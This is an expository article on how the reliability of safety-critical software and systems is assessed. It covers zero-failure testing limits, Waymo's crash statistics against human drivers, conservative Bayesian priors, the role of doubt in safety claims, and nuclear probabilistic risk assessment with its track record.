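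Systems that rarely have to act are much easier to test. A flight control program may process ten inputs a second, so a ten-hour flight contains 360,000 chances to fail. The shutdown system might face one demand a year. If a realistic test takes ten minutes, 2,995 tests take three weeks. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) gives a required failure probability of 10⁻⁷ for the protection system of the Sizewell B reactor, which would take about 570 years to test in the same way. The 10⁻⁹ it reports for a later British reactor design would take a hundred times longer. Faster simulation can shorten these times, provided the simulator is realistic and somebody can check every outcome.

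### What the two papers concluded

Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody can quantify the reliability of life-critical software by experiment. Engineers have to either lower the requirement to a level that tests can demonstrate or give up on measuring whether they have met it, and Butler and Finelli found neither option appealing.

Littlewood and Strigini also saw no way to validate extreme reliability in complex software before extensive operational use. But they gave more attention to designing the wider system so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. A plant, for example, can have a separate, simple safety mechanism that does not share the software's faults. They cited guidelines for the British nuclear industry that never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability lower than 10⁻⁴.

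In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it absurd to apply one limit to every system, as many later readers of such figures had done. Developers can gather very different amounts of evidence about a few lines of code in a protection system and about a national air traffic control network. Littlewood and Strigini's calculation shows how much failure-free operation a particular claim needs at a particular confidence, so developers can judge whether they can obtain it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all cases.

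A thousand failure-free hours cannot support a claim about a billion hours, and a regulator who approves a system anyway is relying on something else. It does not follow that failure probabilities should be abandoned, or that certification without them is justified. Yet Littlewood and Strigini report that colleagues they respect oppose any failure probability for design faults, on the grounds that demanding one wastes money and tempts people to delude themselves. Others used the 1993 result to defend certification without any such number. Littlewood and Strigini see a benefit in probabilistic reasoning because it can expose limited grounds for confidence before a system goes into service.

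### When 3,000 tests are worth less than 3,000

The formula is only as good as its assumptions, and all of them can fail on the shutdown system.

**The tests must resemble real use.** Suppose one real demand in ten involves a sudden jump in temperature, but the testers only raised the temperature slowly. Their 2,995 successes provide no direct evidence about sudden jumps. If the system fails on 2% of those jumps, it fails on 2 demands in 1,000 overall, which is twice the permitted rate. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same software can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and in 1993 they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another.

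**The demands must be independent.** A tester might write 300 scenarios and run each one ten times with slightly different numbers. If the small changes never affect the outcome, all ten runs succeed or fail together, and the 3,000 tests provide only as much information as 300. They then support a claim of no more than one failure in a hundred demands, at 95% confidence. If the changes sometimes matter, the effective number of tests lies between 300 and 3,000, and the testers need some knowledge of the software to estimate it.

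**The system must stay the same.** If the software fails on demand 2,000 and the engineers correct the fault, the corrected program is a new program, and on a strict reading its count starts at zero. This applies even to a one-line change, because a bad repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nothing limits how much worse. They cite evidence that, for some large systems with a long history of repairs, the next repair was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Regular updates also restart the count. If 3,000 failure-free demands are spread evenly over ten releases, the current release has handled only 300 of them. Counting the other 2,700 requires a separate argument that the updates did no harm.

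The testers must notice the failures. If the test oracle catches only half of them, a system with p = 0.001 shows a failure on one demand in 2,000, so the testers need about 6,000 clean demands instead of 3,000. Littlewood and Strigini expect this problem to grow as computing gets cheaper, since developers can now simulate enormous numbers of demands and the remaining doubt is about the simulator and the oracle.

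### Driverless cars: from a forecast to a record

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure formula to automated driving in *Driving to Safety*. The American road death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. A fleet of driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the cars' own death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went into service.

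Their calculation still holds, but driverless cars have since accumulated the miles in service. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published data on the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026 in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta.

The human benchmark is a crash rate calculated from police-reported crashes and estimated mileage in the counties where the taxis operate. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets and exclude freeways. Because crash rates differ a lot within a city, they give more weight to the areas where the taxis drive most. For crashes that cause injuries of any severity, they raise the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

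Waymo's published differences and percentages imply the counts below. Waymo calculates the intervals for its crash rates with an exact method for rare, independent events. The intervals in the last column come from applying that method to these counts and treating the human benchmark as exactly known.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
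| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault. If another driver hits a stopped Waymo taxi from behind, the crash is included unless the taxi was legally parked.

Driving data can support these claims, while aviation's tests fall short, because the human crash rate is a much easier target. Human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with serious injuries or deaths per million miles on these streets. At 25 miles per hour, that is one crash in roughly 190,000 hours, while an aircraft system is allowed only one failure in a billion hours.

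### How far to trust the comparison

The intervals in the table account only for chance variation, so the choice of benchmark deserves at least as much attention. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 crashes per million miles, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

The average human driver is also a fairly weak benchmark, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers in newer vehicles, which have modern driver assistance. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury, almost the same reductions as against all drivers. A comparison with sober,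 attentive drivers would be even more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The same method as before gives an interval of about 60% to 76% for this reduction, accounting only for chance variation. Injury crashes were 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

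The 64% figure depends partly on judgement. As *Rise of the machines* explains, companies must report far more minor collisions than drivers tell the police about, so the researchers read each crash narrative and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported it. If they had counted 20% more crashes, the reduction would have been 62%. The method is also biased towards understating the reduction, because it compares crashes that a reasonable person would report with crashes that people actually reported, and people leave many out.

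IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. City figures can look better than they are. In June 2026, Waymo reported no crashes with serious injuries or deaths in Atlanta, where a typical driver would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. That is a 100% reduction, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of having none either.

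This comparison depends on the same kinds of assumptions as a test of the shutdown system. The taxis drove through almost no snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways, so it provides little evidence about either. Crashes may not be fully independent, because the same software drives every car and a fault in it could affect many cars on one day. If so, the intervals are too narrow. Unnoticed failures are a smaller worry, since the cars' sensors record collisions and federal rules require companies to report any crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment. But a crash is counted as serious only after Waymo has obtained a police report that confirms the severity. Even if the count of serious crashes were nine instead of three, the reduction would be about 84%.

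Software updates are harder to deal with. Waymo combines all its releases because dividing the miles would leave too few for each. The combined record is therefore an average over many software versions. Its steadiness is somewhat reassuring. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison that found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and the figure is 82% after 271.3 million. Most of the miles are recent, so a large deterioration in the newer releases would probably show in the combined figure.

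The zero-failure formula implies that Waymo's fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to support the claim that a new release causes serious crashes less often than human drivers do. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so this would take roughly three and a half weeks, with the release already on the road. Waymo therefore uses a safety case completed beforehand, rather than the crash record, to decide whether a release is safe enough.

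### Injuries, serious injuries and deaths

The data now support the claim that, on the streets where it operates, this fleet has been involved in far fewer crashes per mile causing injuries of any severity than human drivers. They support the same claim for serious-injury crashes across the five cities combined. The size of the serious-injury reduction is uncertain because the estimate rests on three crashes, but its interval starts at 85%, so there is little doubt that the fleet's rate is lower.

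Waymo writes that it has not driven far enough to detect a difference in deaths, and it does not list fatal crashes separately. Its fleet has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a record without a single death, whoever was at fault. The same condition applies to the lower figure of 224 million miles, which the formula gives with the American rate for 2022. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts that rate at 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles.

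At that national rate, we would expect about 3.6 deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 2.6% chance of no deaths, a 12% chance of at most one and a 51% chance of at most three. Waymo's three crashes with serious injuries or deaths could include anywhere from zero to three fatal crashes, so the published total could be good evidence that the fleet is less deadly than human drivers, or almost no evidence. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads.

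The drop in serious injuries implies fewer deaths if Waymo's serious crashes are no more likely to kill than those of human drivers. That assumption is plausible, but three crashes are far too few to test it. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in them. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes that kill people now, but it cannot cover a fatal mistake that only an automated driver would make, because human drivers had caused all the reconstructed crashes.

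## Can prior belief make up for too little data?

An engineer who has only test evidence needs 2,995 failure-free demands to claim, with 95% confidence, that the shutdown system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. Engineers usually have other evidence too. The software may be short, analysts may have checked it line by line, and the same team's earlier systems may have run for years without trouble. Bayesian inference lets an assessor combine this evidence with the test results.

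The assessor first assigns a probability, called the prior, to each possible value of the failure probability p. After n successes in a row, the assessor multiplies the prior probability of each value by (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of such a run, and rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose p could only be one in 10,000 or one in 100, and the assessor thinks the two equally likely. With the lower p, the system would handle 200 demands without failure 98% of the time, and with the higher p, about 13% of the time. After 200 successes, the assessor should be about 88% sure that p is one in 10,000, since 0.980/(0.980 + 0.134) = 0.88.

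### How a convenient prior creates confidence

A full prior has to cover every possible value of p from 0 to 1, and few experts can supply one. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues note in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that even one or two points of the distribution are hard to elicit. Analysts therefore often choose a standard curve because it looks plausible or makes the algebra easy. The table gives the number of failure-free demands that would then justify 95% confidence that p is below 0.001.

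| Prior | Failure-free demands |
|---|---|
| Every value of p is equally likely (the uniform prior) | 2,994 |
| The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice in statistics | about 1,920 |
| Every power of ten is equally likely, down to 10⁻⁷ | about 600 |
| Every power of ten is equally likely, down to 10⁻¹² | about 240 |

An analyst could present any of these as neutral. The last two differ only in the smallest value of p they allow. Nobody has evidence about whether the shutdown system could fail as rarely as once in a hundred billion demands, but an analyst who allows for it starts with a 75% chance that p is below 0.001, instead of 57%, and needs about 360 fewer tests.

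Such assumptions do little harm when the data outweigh them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that safety assessors rarely have that much data. The system's record may contain no failures, and the conclusion then depends heavily on details of the curve that nobody meant to assert.

### The least favourable prior

In conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers at City University in London have developed since about 2011, the assessor states only a belief that the evidence can justify, such as "I am 90% confident that p is no higher than 0.0001". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

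Let t be the assessor's prior confidence that p is at most e, and let b be the higher bound that the safety case needs. After n failure-free demands, the lowest confidence that p is at most b is

t(1 − e)ⁿ / [t(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − t)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With t = 0.9, e = 0.0001 and b = 0.001, about 830 demands give 95%.

The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that p = 0.0001 rather than 0.001. A system with p = 0.0001 would get through 830 demands without failure 92% of the time, compared with 44% for a system with p = 0.001. The 830 successes multiply the odds by about 2.1, raising them to 19 to 1, or a probability of 95%.

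The least favourable prior contains only those two values of p because the assessor's statement fixes how much probability lies on each side of e, but not where on each side it lies. Failure-free demands favour low values of p, so the 90% helps the claim least if it all sits at e, the highest value it can take. The other 10% weakens the claim most if it sits just above b, where a system misses the target but is hard to tell apart from one that meets it. If it lay below b, it would support the claim, and if it lay far above b, a few dozen successes would nearly rule it out.

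The two-point prior is only for finding the lowest confidence that the stated belief allows, and no assessor thinks that p must be one of two numbers.

The resulting 95% is a degree of belief, whereas the 95% from 2,995 tests is the chance that those tests would reveal an inadequate system. A system that narrowly misses the target would pass the 830-demand test 44% of the time, so passing is weak evidence on its own, and most of the belief was already held before testing began.

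Much therefore depends on t.

| Prior confidence that p is at most 0.0001 | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence that p is at most 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 70% | 2,329 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

An assessor who starts at t = 50% needs more tests than an engineer who uses no prior. In the worst case, even the good system has p = 0.0001 and a 28% chance of failing at least once in 3,270 demands, so a clean record does less to distinguish it from a bad one. The prior saves tests only when t is above about 56%.

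The assessor can never claim a bound lower than e, however many successes follow, because the stated belief gives no reason to think that p is lower. The method also doesn't make extreme targets practical to demonstrate. For the aviation figure of one failure in a billion hours, an assessor who was 90% confident of a rate ten times lower would still need 830 million failure-free hours, or about 95,000 years, compared with 340,000 years without that belief.

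### Cars, updates and a first failure

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to driverless cars. Without prior evidence, a company needs Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers. If the developers aim for a death rate a hundred times lower than the human one, and an assessor is 90% confident that they have achieved it, 69 million miles are enough. If the assessor is only 10% confident, the company needs 476 million.

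The 90% has to come from something other than the miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest a separate safety subsystem that can stop the car without relying on machine learning. Such a subsystem can be simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means, and the record of similar subsystems would indicate how often such verification is right.

They also extended the method to software updates, which on a strict reading reset the mileage count to zero. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million. The last figure is more than twice what the old version needed because the assessor has replaced strong confidence that the old version met its design goal with a weaker belief that the new version is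 at least as good as the old one.

A single death greatly changes the calculation. To support a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the conservative method needs 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a uniform prior. The death moves the worst-case position of the 90% from the design goal to the lowest rate that Zhao and colleagues thought physically possible, 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. A death would be extremely unlikely in a car that safe, so it counts heavily against the belief that the car meets the design goal.

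Each of these results needed its own proof. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (November 2025) give a general solution for an assessor who states any number of such beliefs and has seen any number of failures. They solve for a slightly different quantity, the probability that the system gets through its next m demands.

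They used it to find out how much of a conclusion can come from the shape of a full prior. With a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands give a 99% chance of getting through the next 46 without failure. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of p: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. With the least favourable prior that has those three probabilities, the same 99% chance requires 46,861 failure-free demands. Other boundaries and targets gave between about 39,000 and 52,000.

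Assuming the smooth shape of the uniform prior had therefore cut the number of tests needed by nine-tenths. The example is extreme, since the three facts leave a 99.99% chance that p is above one in 10,000, and hardly anyone who had built a protection system carefully would be so pessimistic. But it shows that a prior can include optimistic assumptions even when it looks pessimistic overall.

Salako and Muhammad's results are harsher if the system fails even once. If the assessor has stated only that "p is probably below e", the guaranteed minimum chance of future success drops to zero, however many successes come before or after the failure. This is because the stated belief is compatible with a perfect system, which the failure rules out, and the remaining doubt puts no upper limit on p. Salako and Muhammad think it would be a mistake to dismiss this result as too conservative. To keep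 a guarantee above zero after a failure, an assessor needs evidence beforehand that the system is very reliable but not perfect.

A cautious prior also cannot make up for poor data. The formulas assume independent demands, and Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence had a large effect. Records can also be too coarse. Software that decides whether to override an automated car's plan can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but a log may record four failures in 50,000 decisions and not which kind they were. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use it conservatively.

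### What a small doubt costs

Sometimes the plant's safety case needs a single number for the chance that the shutdown system fails on the next demand. If the assessor has confidence 1 − x that p is at most y, and again assumes the worst if that is wrong, the number can be as high as

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

Bloomfield and colleagues applied this bound to a practice they had seen in real safety cases. Engineers build a strong argument that p is below 0.0001, claim only that it is below 0.001, and treat the weaker claim as certain. This is valid only if x + y − xy is at most 0.001. With y = 0.0001, x can be at most about 0.0009, so the engineers need 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim.

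Doubt and failure probability enter the formula in the same way, so nobody can claim a failure probability smaller than their own doubt. To support a claim of one in 1,000, even an argument that the system can never fail would need 99.9% confidence. A claim of one in 100,000 would need more than 99.999%, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that a real expert would express such confidence, or that others would believe it.

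The licensing of the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s involved similar reasoning. According to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ for the software-based part of the protection system. A review of the plant found that 10⁻³ was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software, and the regulators accepted that figure. Tests after licensing supported the figure with high confidence. But nobody had made clear how confident the regulators were in that figure at the time, or how confident they needed to be.

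Doubt also raises the average value of p under milder assumptions than a system that always fails. Bloomfield and colleagues modelled an expert whose beliefs about p follow a smooth distribution with a long tail towards higher values and a most likely value of 0.003. If the expert is about 67% confident that p is below 0.01, the average is 0.01, more than three times the most likely value.

Operating experience quickly rules out the worst possibilities, since a system that always fails cannot handle even one demand. After n successes, the possibility that adds most to the bound on the probability of failure is a system that fails roughly once in n demands, and it adds less as n grows. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an expert who is 99% confident that p is below 0.0005. The bound on the probability that the next demand fails starts at 0.0105 and falls to about 0.0006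 after only 50 successes.

It then levels off at 0.0005, unless the expert also thinks that the software may have no faults. After 1,000 successes, the bound is 0.000504 without that belief, but 0.000032 if the expert's 99% includes a 90% chance that the software has no faults. A very simple design and a formal proof of correctness could support such a strong belief. The researchers think experts would be more comfortable with it than with the claim that a complex program has faults that almost never cause a failure.

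How much a run of successes helps depends on whether the assessor asks about the chance of failure on the next demand or about confidence that p is below a target. For the earlier assessor, who is 90% confident that p is at most 0.0001, about 45 successes bring the chance of failure on the next demand below 0.001. They raise confidence that p itself is below 0.001 only from 90% to 90.4%, because they make a very bad system unlikely but leave one that slightly misses the target almost as plausible as before.

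For the same reason, a prior that is conservative for one question can be far too optimistic for another. Before any tests, the two-point prior from the earlier calculation gives a chance of failure on the next demand of 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.00019. The true worst case is about 0.1, more than 500 times higher. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst-case prior for one question to answer another always errs towards optimism.

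### If the argument is wrong

The worst case does not have to be a system that always fails. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024), it is a failure probability that the assessor can defend as an upper limit:

(confidence in the argument) × (risk if it is right) + (doubt) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose an argument supports a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, the assessor is 99% confident in it, and the failure probability is at most 10⁻³ if the argument is wrong. The overall failure probability is then at most 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about 10⁻⁵. This bound is ten thousand times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Improving the claim from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would therefore change the bound very little. The developers would do better to reduce the doubt about the argument, or to limit how likely the system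 is to fail if the argument is wrong.

Physicists' assurances about particle colliders raise the same problem. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) separates the risk of disaster if a safety argument is sound from the risk if it fails, and points out that the argument for one collider, the RHIC, contained a significant flaw that experts missed at the time. If one such argument in 10,000 has a serious error, a calculated risk of one in a billion is of little use until somebody also estimates the risk if the argument fails, which is the hardest part of the formula to obtain.

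Certified systems have failed in this way. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) cites the Boeing 737 MAX, which was approved on the basis of a safety claim that proved wrong in operation.

Strigini (2025) discussed the consequences for airliners in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, slides for a workshop of IFIP's working group on dependable computing (WG 10.4). If 90% of newly certified models had an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight and the other 10% had one of 10⁻², a passenger who knew nothing more about a new model would face a risk of up to about 10⁻³ per flight. These numbers are illustrative.

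Strigini's remedy is to add a weaker backup claim that would still hold if the main one were wrong. The developers might say that even if the 10⁻⁷ figure is wrong, other facts about the design support 10⁻⁴. Those facts would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain, but regulators like to see them, and Strigini thinks the regulators are right.

In the airliner example, a certain backup claim of 10⁻⁴ reduces the initial risk from 10⁻³ to about 10⁻⁵. If the backup claim has a 10% chance of being wrong as well, and the risk is 10⁻² when both are wrong, the overall risk is about 10⁻⁴. Much of the benefit therefore depends on whether one mistake, such as an error in a shared hazard analysis, could invalidate both claims.

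Backup claims help most at the start. Once an aircraft type has made well over 10,000 flights without an accident, its record is evidence against the same high accident rates that a backup claim of 10⁻⁴ rules out, so the backup adds little. A stronger main claim helps only in the long run, because it lowers the level that the risk approaches as flights accumulate. A nuclear shutdown system that faces one demand a year will not build up a comparable record in service unless realistic tests can stand in for demands, so a backup claim may help more there than another factor of ten in the main claim.

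### Where the 90% comes from

All these calculations start from someone's confidence in an argument, which is itself an expert judgement. Conservative inference keeps out beliefs the assessor didn't mean to state, but it can't correct a stated belief that is wrong. If only 70% of arguments as good as this one are correct, 830 successes guarantee only about 83% confidence in the shutdown system, but an assessor who started from 90% confidence in the argument will report 95%.

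Experts can also disagree widely about the same system. Bloomfield and colleagues gave 12 experts a description of a safety-critical system, answered their requests for more information and let them discuss their judgements. Nine ended up about 90% confident, as a group, that its failure probability was below 0.01. The other three had serious doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. If assessors of the shutdown system split in a similar way, those who were 90% confident would ask for 830 tests and those who were 10% confident would ask for 5,710.

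The method at least makes that disagreement visible. Anyone who distrusts the 90% can enter another figure and see how many more tests the claim needs. With 5,710 successes, even the assessor who began at 10% reaches 95%. An assessor who begins at 90% must base that figure on evidence other than those tests, because otherwise the tests would count twice.

A confidence of 90% is also low enough to check, unlike an expert's estimate of a one-in-a-thousand event. By the zero-failure formula, if 29 earlier arguments of the same kind were all correct, that would give 95% confidence that such arguments are right at least 90% of the time. Without operating experience, a claim of 0.001 needs a confidence of 99.91%, and supporting that figure in the same way would take more than 3,300 arguments, all correct. No industry is likely to have that many comparable safety cases.

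Even the 29 would be hard to collect. Someone has to judge that the earlier systems were similar enough, and it takes about 30,000 failure-free demands to establish that just one of them had a failure probability below 0.0001. Large errors in past claims are much easier to detect than small ones. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini want companies and regulators to study how often safety claims have been wrong, and by how much. In his slides, Strigini announces an analysis of airworthiness directives, the orders by which aviation authorities require operators to correct unsafe conditions. Such records could replace part of the judgement behind the 90%. They could also supply the other number that assessors now mostly guess, the risk if the argument is wrong.

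## How accurate are models that compute accident risk from component failures?

Plant managers need to know how often a serious accident will happen, but they rarely have a record of such accidents to count. Probabilistic risk assessment, also known as quantitative risk assessment, computes the frequency from smaller events that do have records, such as pumps that don't start and valves that stick. Analysts model the chains of failures that lead to an accident and combine the probabilities of the individual failures.

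### From a stuck valve to an accident

Suppose the plant overheats about once a year. Two barriers can prevent an accident: the shutdown system, and an emergency cooling system that should limit the temperature if the shutdown fails. An event tree starts at the overheating, called the initiating event, and branches at each barrier.

```
Plant overheats: once a year
  shutdown works (0.9994): plant stops safely
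  shutdown fails (0.0006)
    emergency cooling works (0.99): minor damage
    emergency cooling fails (0.01): ACCIDENT
```

Multiplying along the last branch gives 1 × 0.0006 × 0.01 = 0.000006 accidents a year, or one in about 170,000 years.

The 0.0006 comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. Any one cause is enough at an OR gate, while all the causes have to occur together at an AND gate. The system in this plant needs two of its three sensors, and closing either of two fuel valves can stop the plant.

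```
SHUTDOWN FAILS: 0.0006
  OR gate:
    two of three sensors stick low: 0.0003
      (three possible pairs, each an AND gate: 0.01 × 0.01)
    software sends no stop signal: 0.0002
    both fuel valves stay open: 0.0001
      (AND gate: 0.01 × 0.01)
```

The probabilities of independent failures multiply at an AND gate, and small probabilities roughly add at an OR gate. Maintenance records could supply the 1% for a sensor or a valve. The software figure is harder to get, because supporting 0.0002 with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 failure-free tests.

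### When the barriers share a cause

Now suppose the emergency cooling has its own sensors, but the same technician calibrates both sets. On one demand in 10,000, a mistake during a single visit has left both systems unable to detect the overheating, which is called a common-cause failure.

Neither barrier looks much worse. The shutdown system's failure probability rises from 0.0006 to 0.0007, still within its target of one in 1,000, and that of the cooling rises from 0.01 to 0.0101. But the accident frequency is now

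0.0001 + 0.0006 × 0.01 = 0.000106 a year

or one in about 9,400 years, which is 18 times as often as before. The technician's mistake accounts for 94% of it. If engineers made every other part of the shutdown system ten times more reliable, the accident frequency would fall by only about 5%. And the figure that matters most, the one in 10,000, is the one least likely to have a record behind it, so it will usually be an expert's estimate.

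Models that ignore shared causes of failure can greatly underestimate risk. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, recounts that in 1966 General Electric put the yearly chance of a catastrophic reactor failure at one in a million. It reached this figure by assuming that each of three major subsystems would fail once in a hundred years and multiplying the three probabilities together. In 2011, a tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at the Fukushima nuclear complex at once. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year and they failed independently, the chance of losing exactly 12 in the same year would be about one in a hundred billion.

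Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, say that mishandling dependence between failures is the most common flaw they have met in these calculations. The smallest failure probability they have seen in a real assessment was 10⁻⁷², for a mechanical containment system. The analysts had assumed that twelve restraining bolts would fail independently. Rae and colleagues also cite a review of 609 aircraft accident and incident reports, which found definite common-cause failures in 11% of them.

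### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400, was the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees in nuclear safety. The US Atomic Energy Commission began it in 1972 to advise Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, the law on liability for nuclear accidents. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over as regulator by the time the study was finished. In its press release, the NRC gave the chance that a reactor accident would kill a given person living near a plant as one in five billion per year.

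After a congressman expressed misgivings, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in 1978. The group could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the stated margins of error were far too narrow, partly because data were lacking and partly because nobody could quantify common-cause failures. The executive summary described the report poorly and made reactors look safer than the study justified. The study's staff had also evaded some cogent criticism of the draft.

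The group still considered fault trees and event trees the best available tool for estimating accident risk, given adequate data. In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress a response that followed both the group's criticism of the study and its support for the method (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the study's figure for the overall risk as reliable, but it supported wider use of the method. Its staff could use the study to compare designs or rank accident sequences, though not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. Anyone who compared nuclear risk with other risks also had to mention how hard it is to have high confidence in estimates far below what experience can confirm. Soon afterwards the NRC told a critic that it had accepted the Lewis report but had not withdrawn its support for the study, according to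 its archive summary of the reply (NRC, 2024).

Ten weeks after the policy statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident involved a small loss of coolant and operator mistakes, and the study had drawn attention to both. According to *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2021), the accident influenced how the method developed up to 1995, when the NRC adopted a formal policy on its use.

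In 1990 the NRC published NUREG-1150, a study of severe accidents at five American plants that gave ranges as well as single figures. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) compares the study's ranges for core damage with those from 1980s industry studies. Core damage means that the fuel has overheated so badly that the radioactive material it releases could endanger the public if it escaped. In most cases, the top of the range was at least about ten times the bottom.

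Even these ranges mostly covered uncertainty about the models' inputs, such as failure rates, and left out uncertainty about the models themselves. NUREG-1150 examined reactors running at power. A French study then showed that, under some conditions, core damage could be about as frequent when a reactor is shut down or at low power, and the NRC had to commission further analyses. For two of the five plants, the estimated risk of early death to an individual was only a factor of ten below the target, even after allowing for the stated uncertainty. Rae and colleagues point out that the reassurance was therefore justified only if the estimate was right to within a factor of ten.

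### Predicted and observed core damage

Such estimates can be checked against the accidents that have happened. Raju counts eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, treating each of the three Fukushima reactors as a separate accident. Siu and colleagues give the results of American risk assessments and the American accident record, which contains only Three Mile Island.

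| Source of the figure | One core-damage accident per |
|---|---|
| World record to 2012 | 1,900 reactor-years |
| American record | 3,800 reactor-years |
| American assessments, mid-1990s | about 10,000 reactor-years |
| Recent American assessments, median | about 20,000 reactor-years |
| Manufacturers' or operators' figures for three newer designs | 1.4 to 10 million reactor-years |

Raju concludes that the record refutes figures like those in the last row beyond any reasonable doubt, even if safety has improved steadily over time or differs between regions. This is clearly right for the reactors that produced the record. But the newer designs had hardly operated, and one of them could improve on earlier reactors by more than a steady trend allows. In that case, its claimed accident frequency depends entirely on the model. Supporting a frequency of one accident in ten million reactor-years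 from experience alone, at 95% confidence, would take 30 million reactor-years without core damage, about 2,000 times the world's total by 2012.

Siu and colleagues object to judging American plants by the worldwide accident record, because it mixes different designs, sites and regulators and doesn't account for the changes made after each accident. Published estimates based on that record range from one accident in 10,000 reactor-years to one in 500, depending on which reactors and accidents the researchers include. Siu and colleagues wrote for the NRC, which relies on these models. George Apostolakis, a longtime defender of the method, started the project while he was an NRC commissioner. Still, their objection is a good one for anyone who wants to know the risk of a particular plant.

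The American record is a fairer test of the American assessments, but a weak one. The chance of at least one case of core damage in the 3,840 American reactor-years would be 32% if the frequency were one in 10,000 reactor-years, and 17% if it were one in 20,000. One accident is compatible with either frequency, and also with one several times higher. The improvement between the two sets of assessments is also hard to interpret, because it partly reflects changes to the plants and partly changes to the models.

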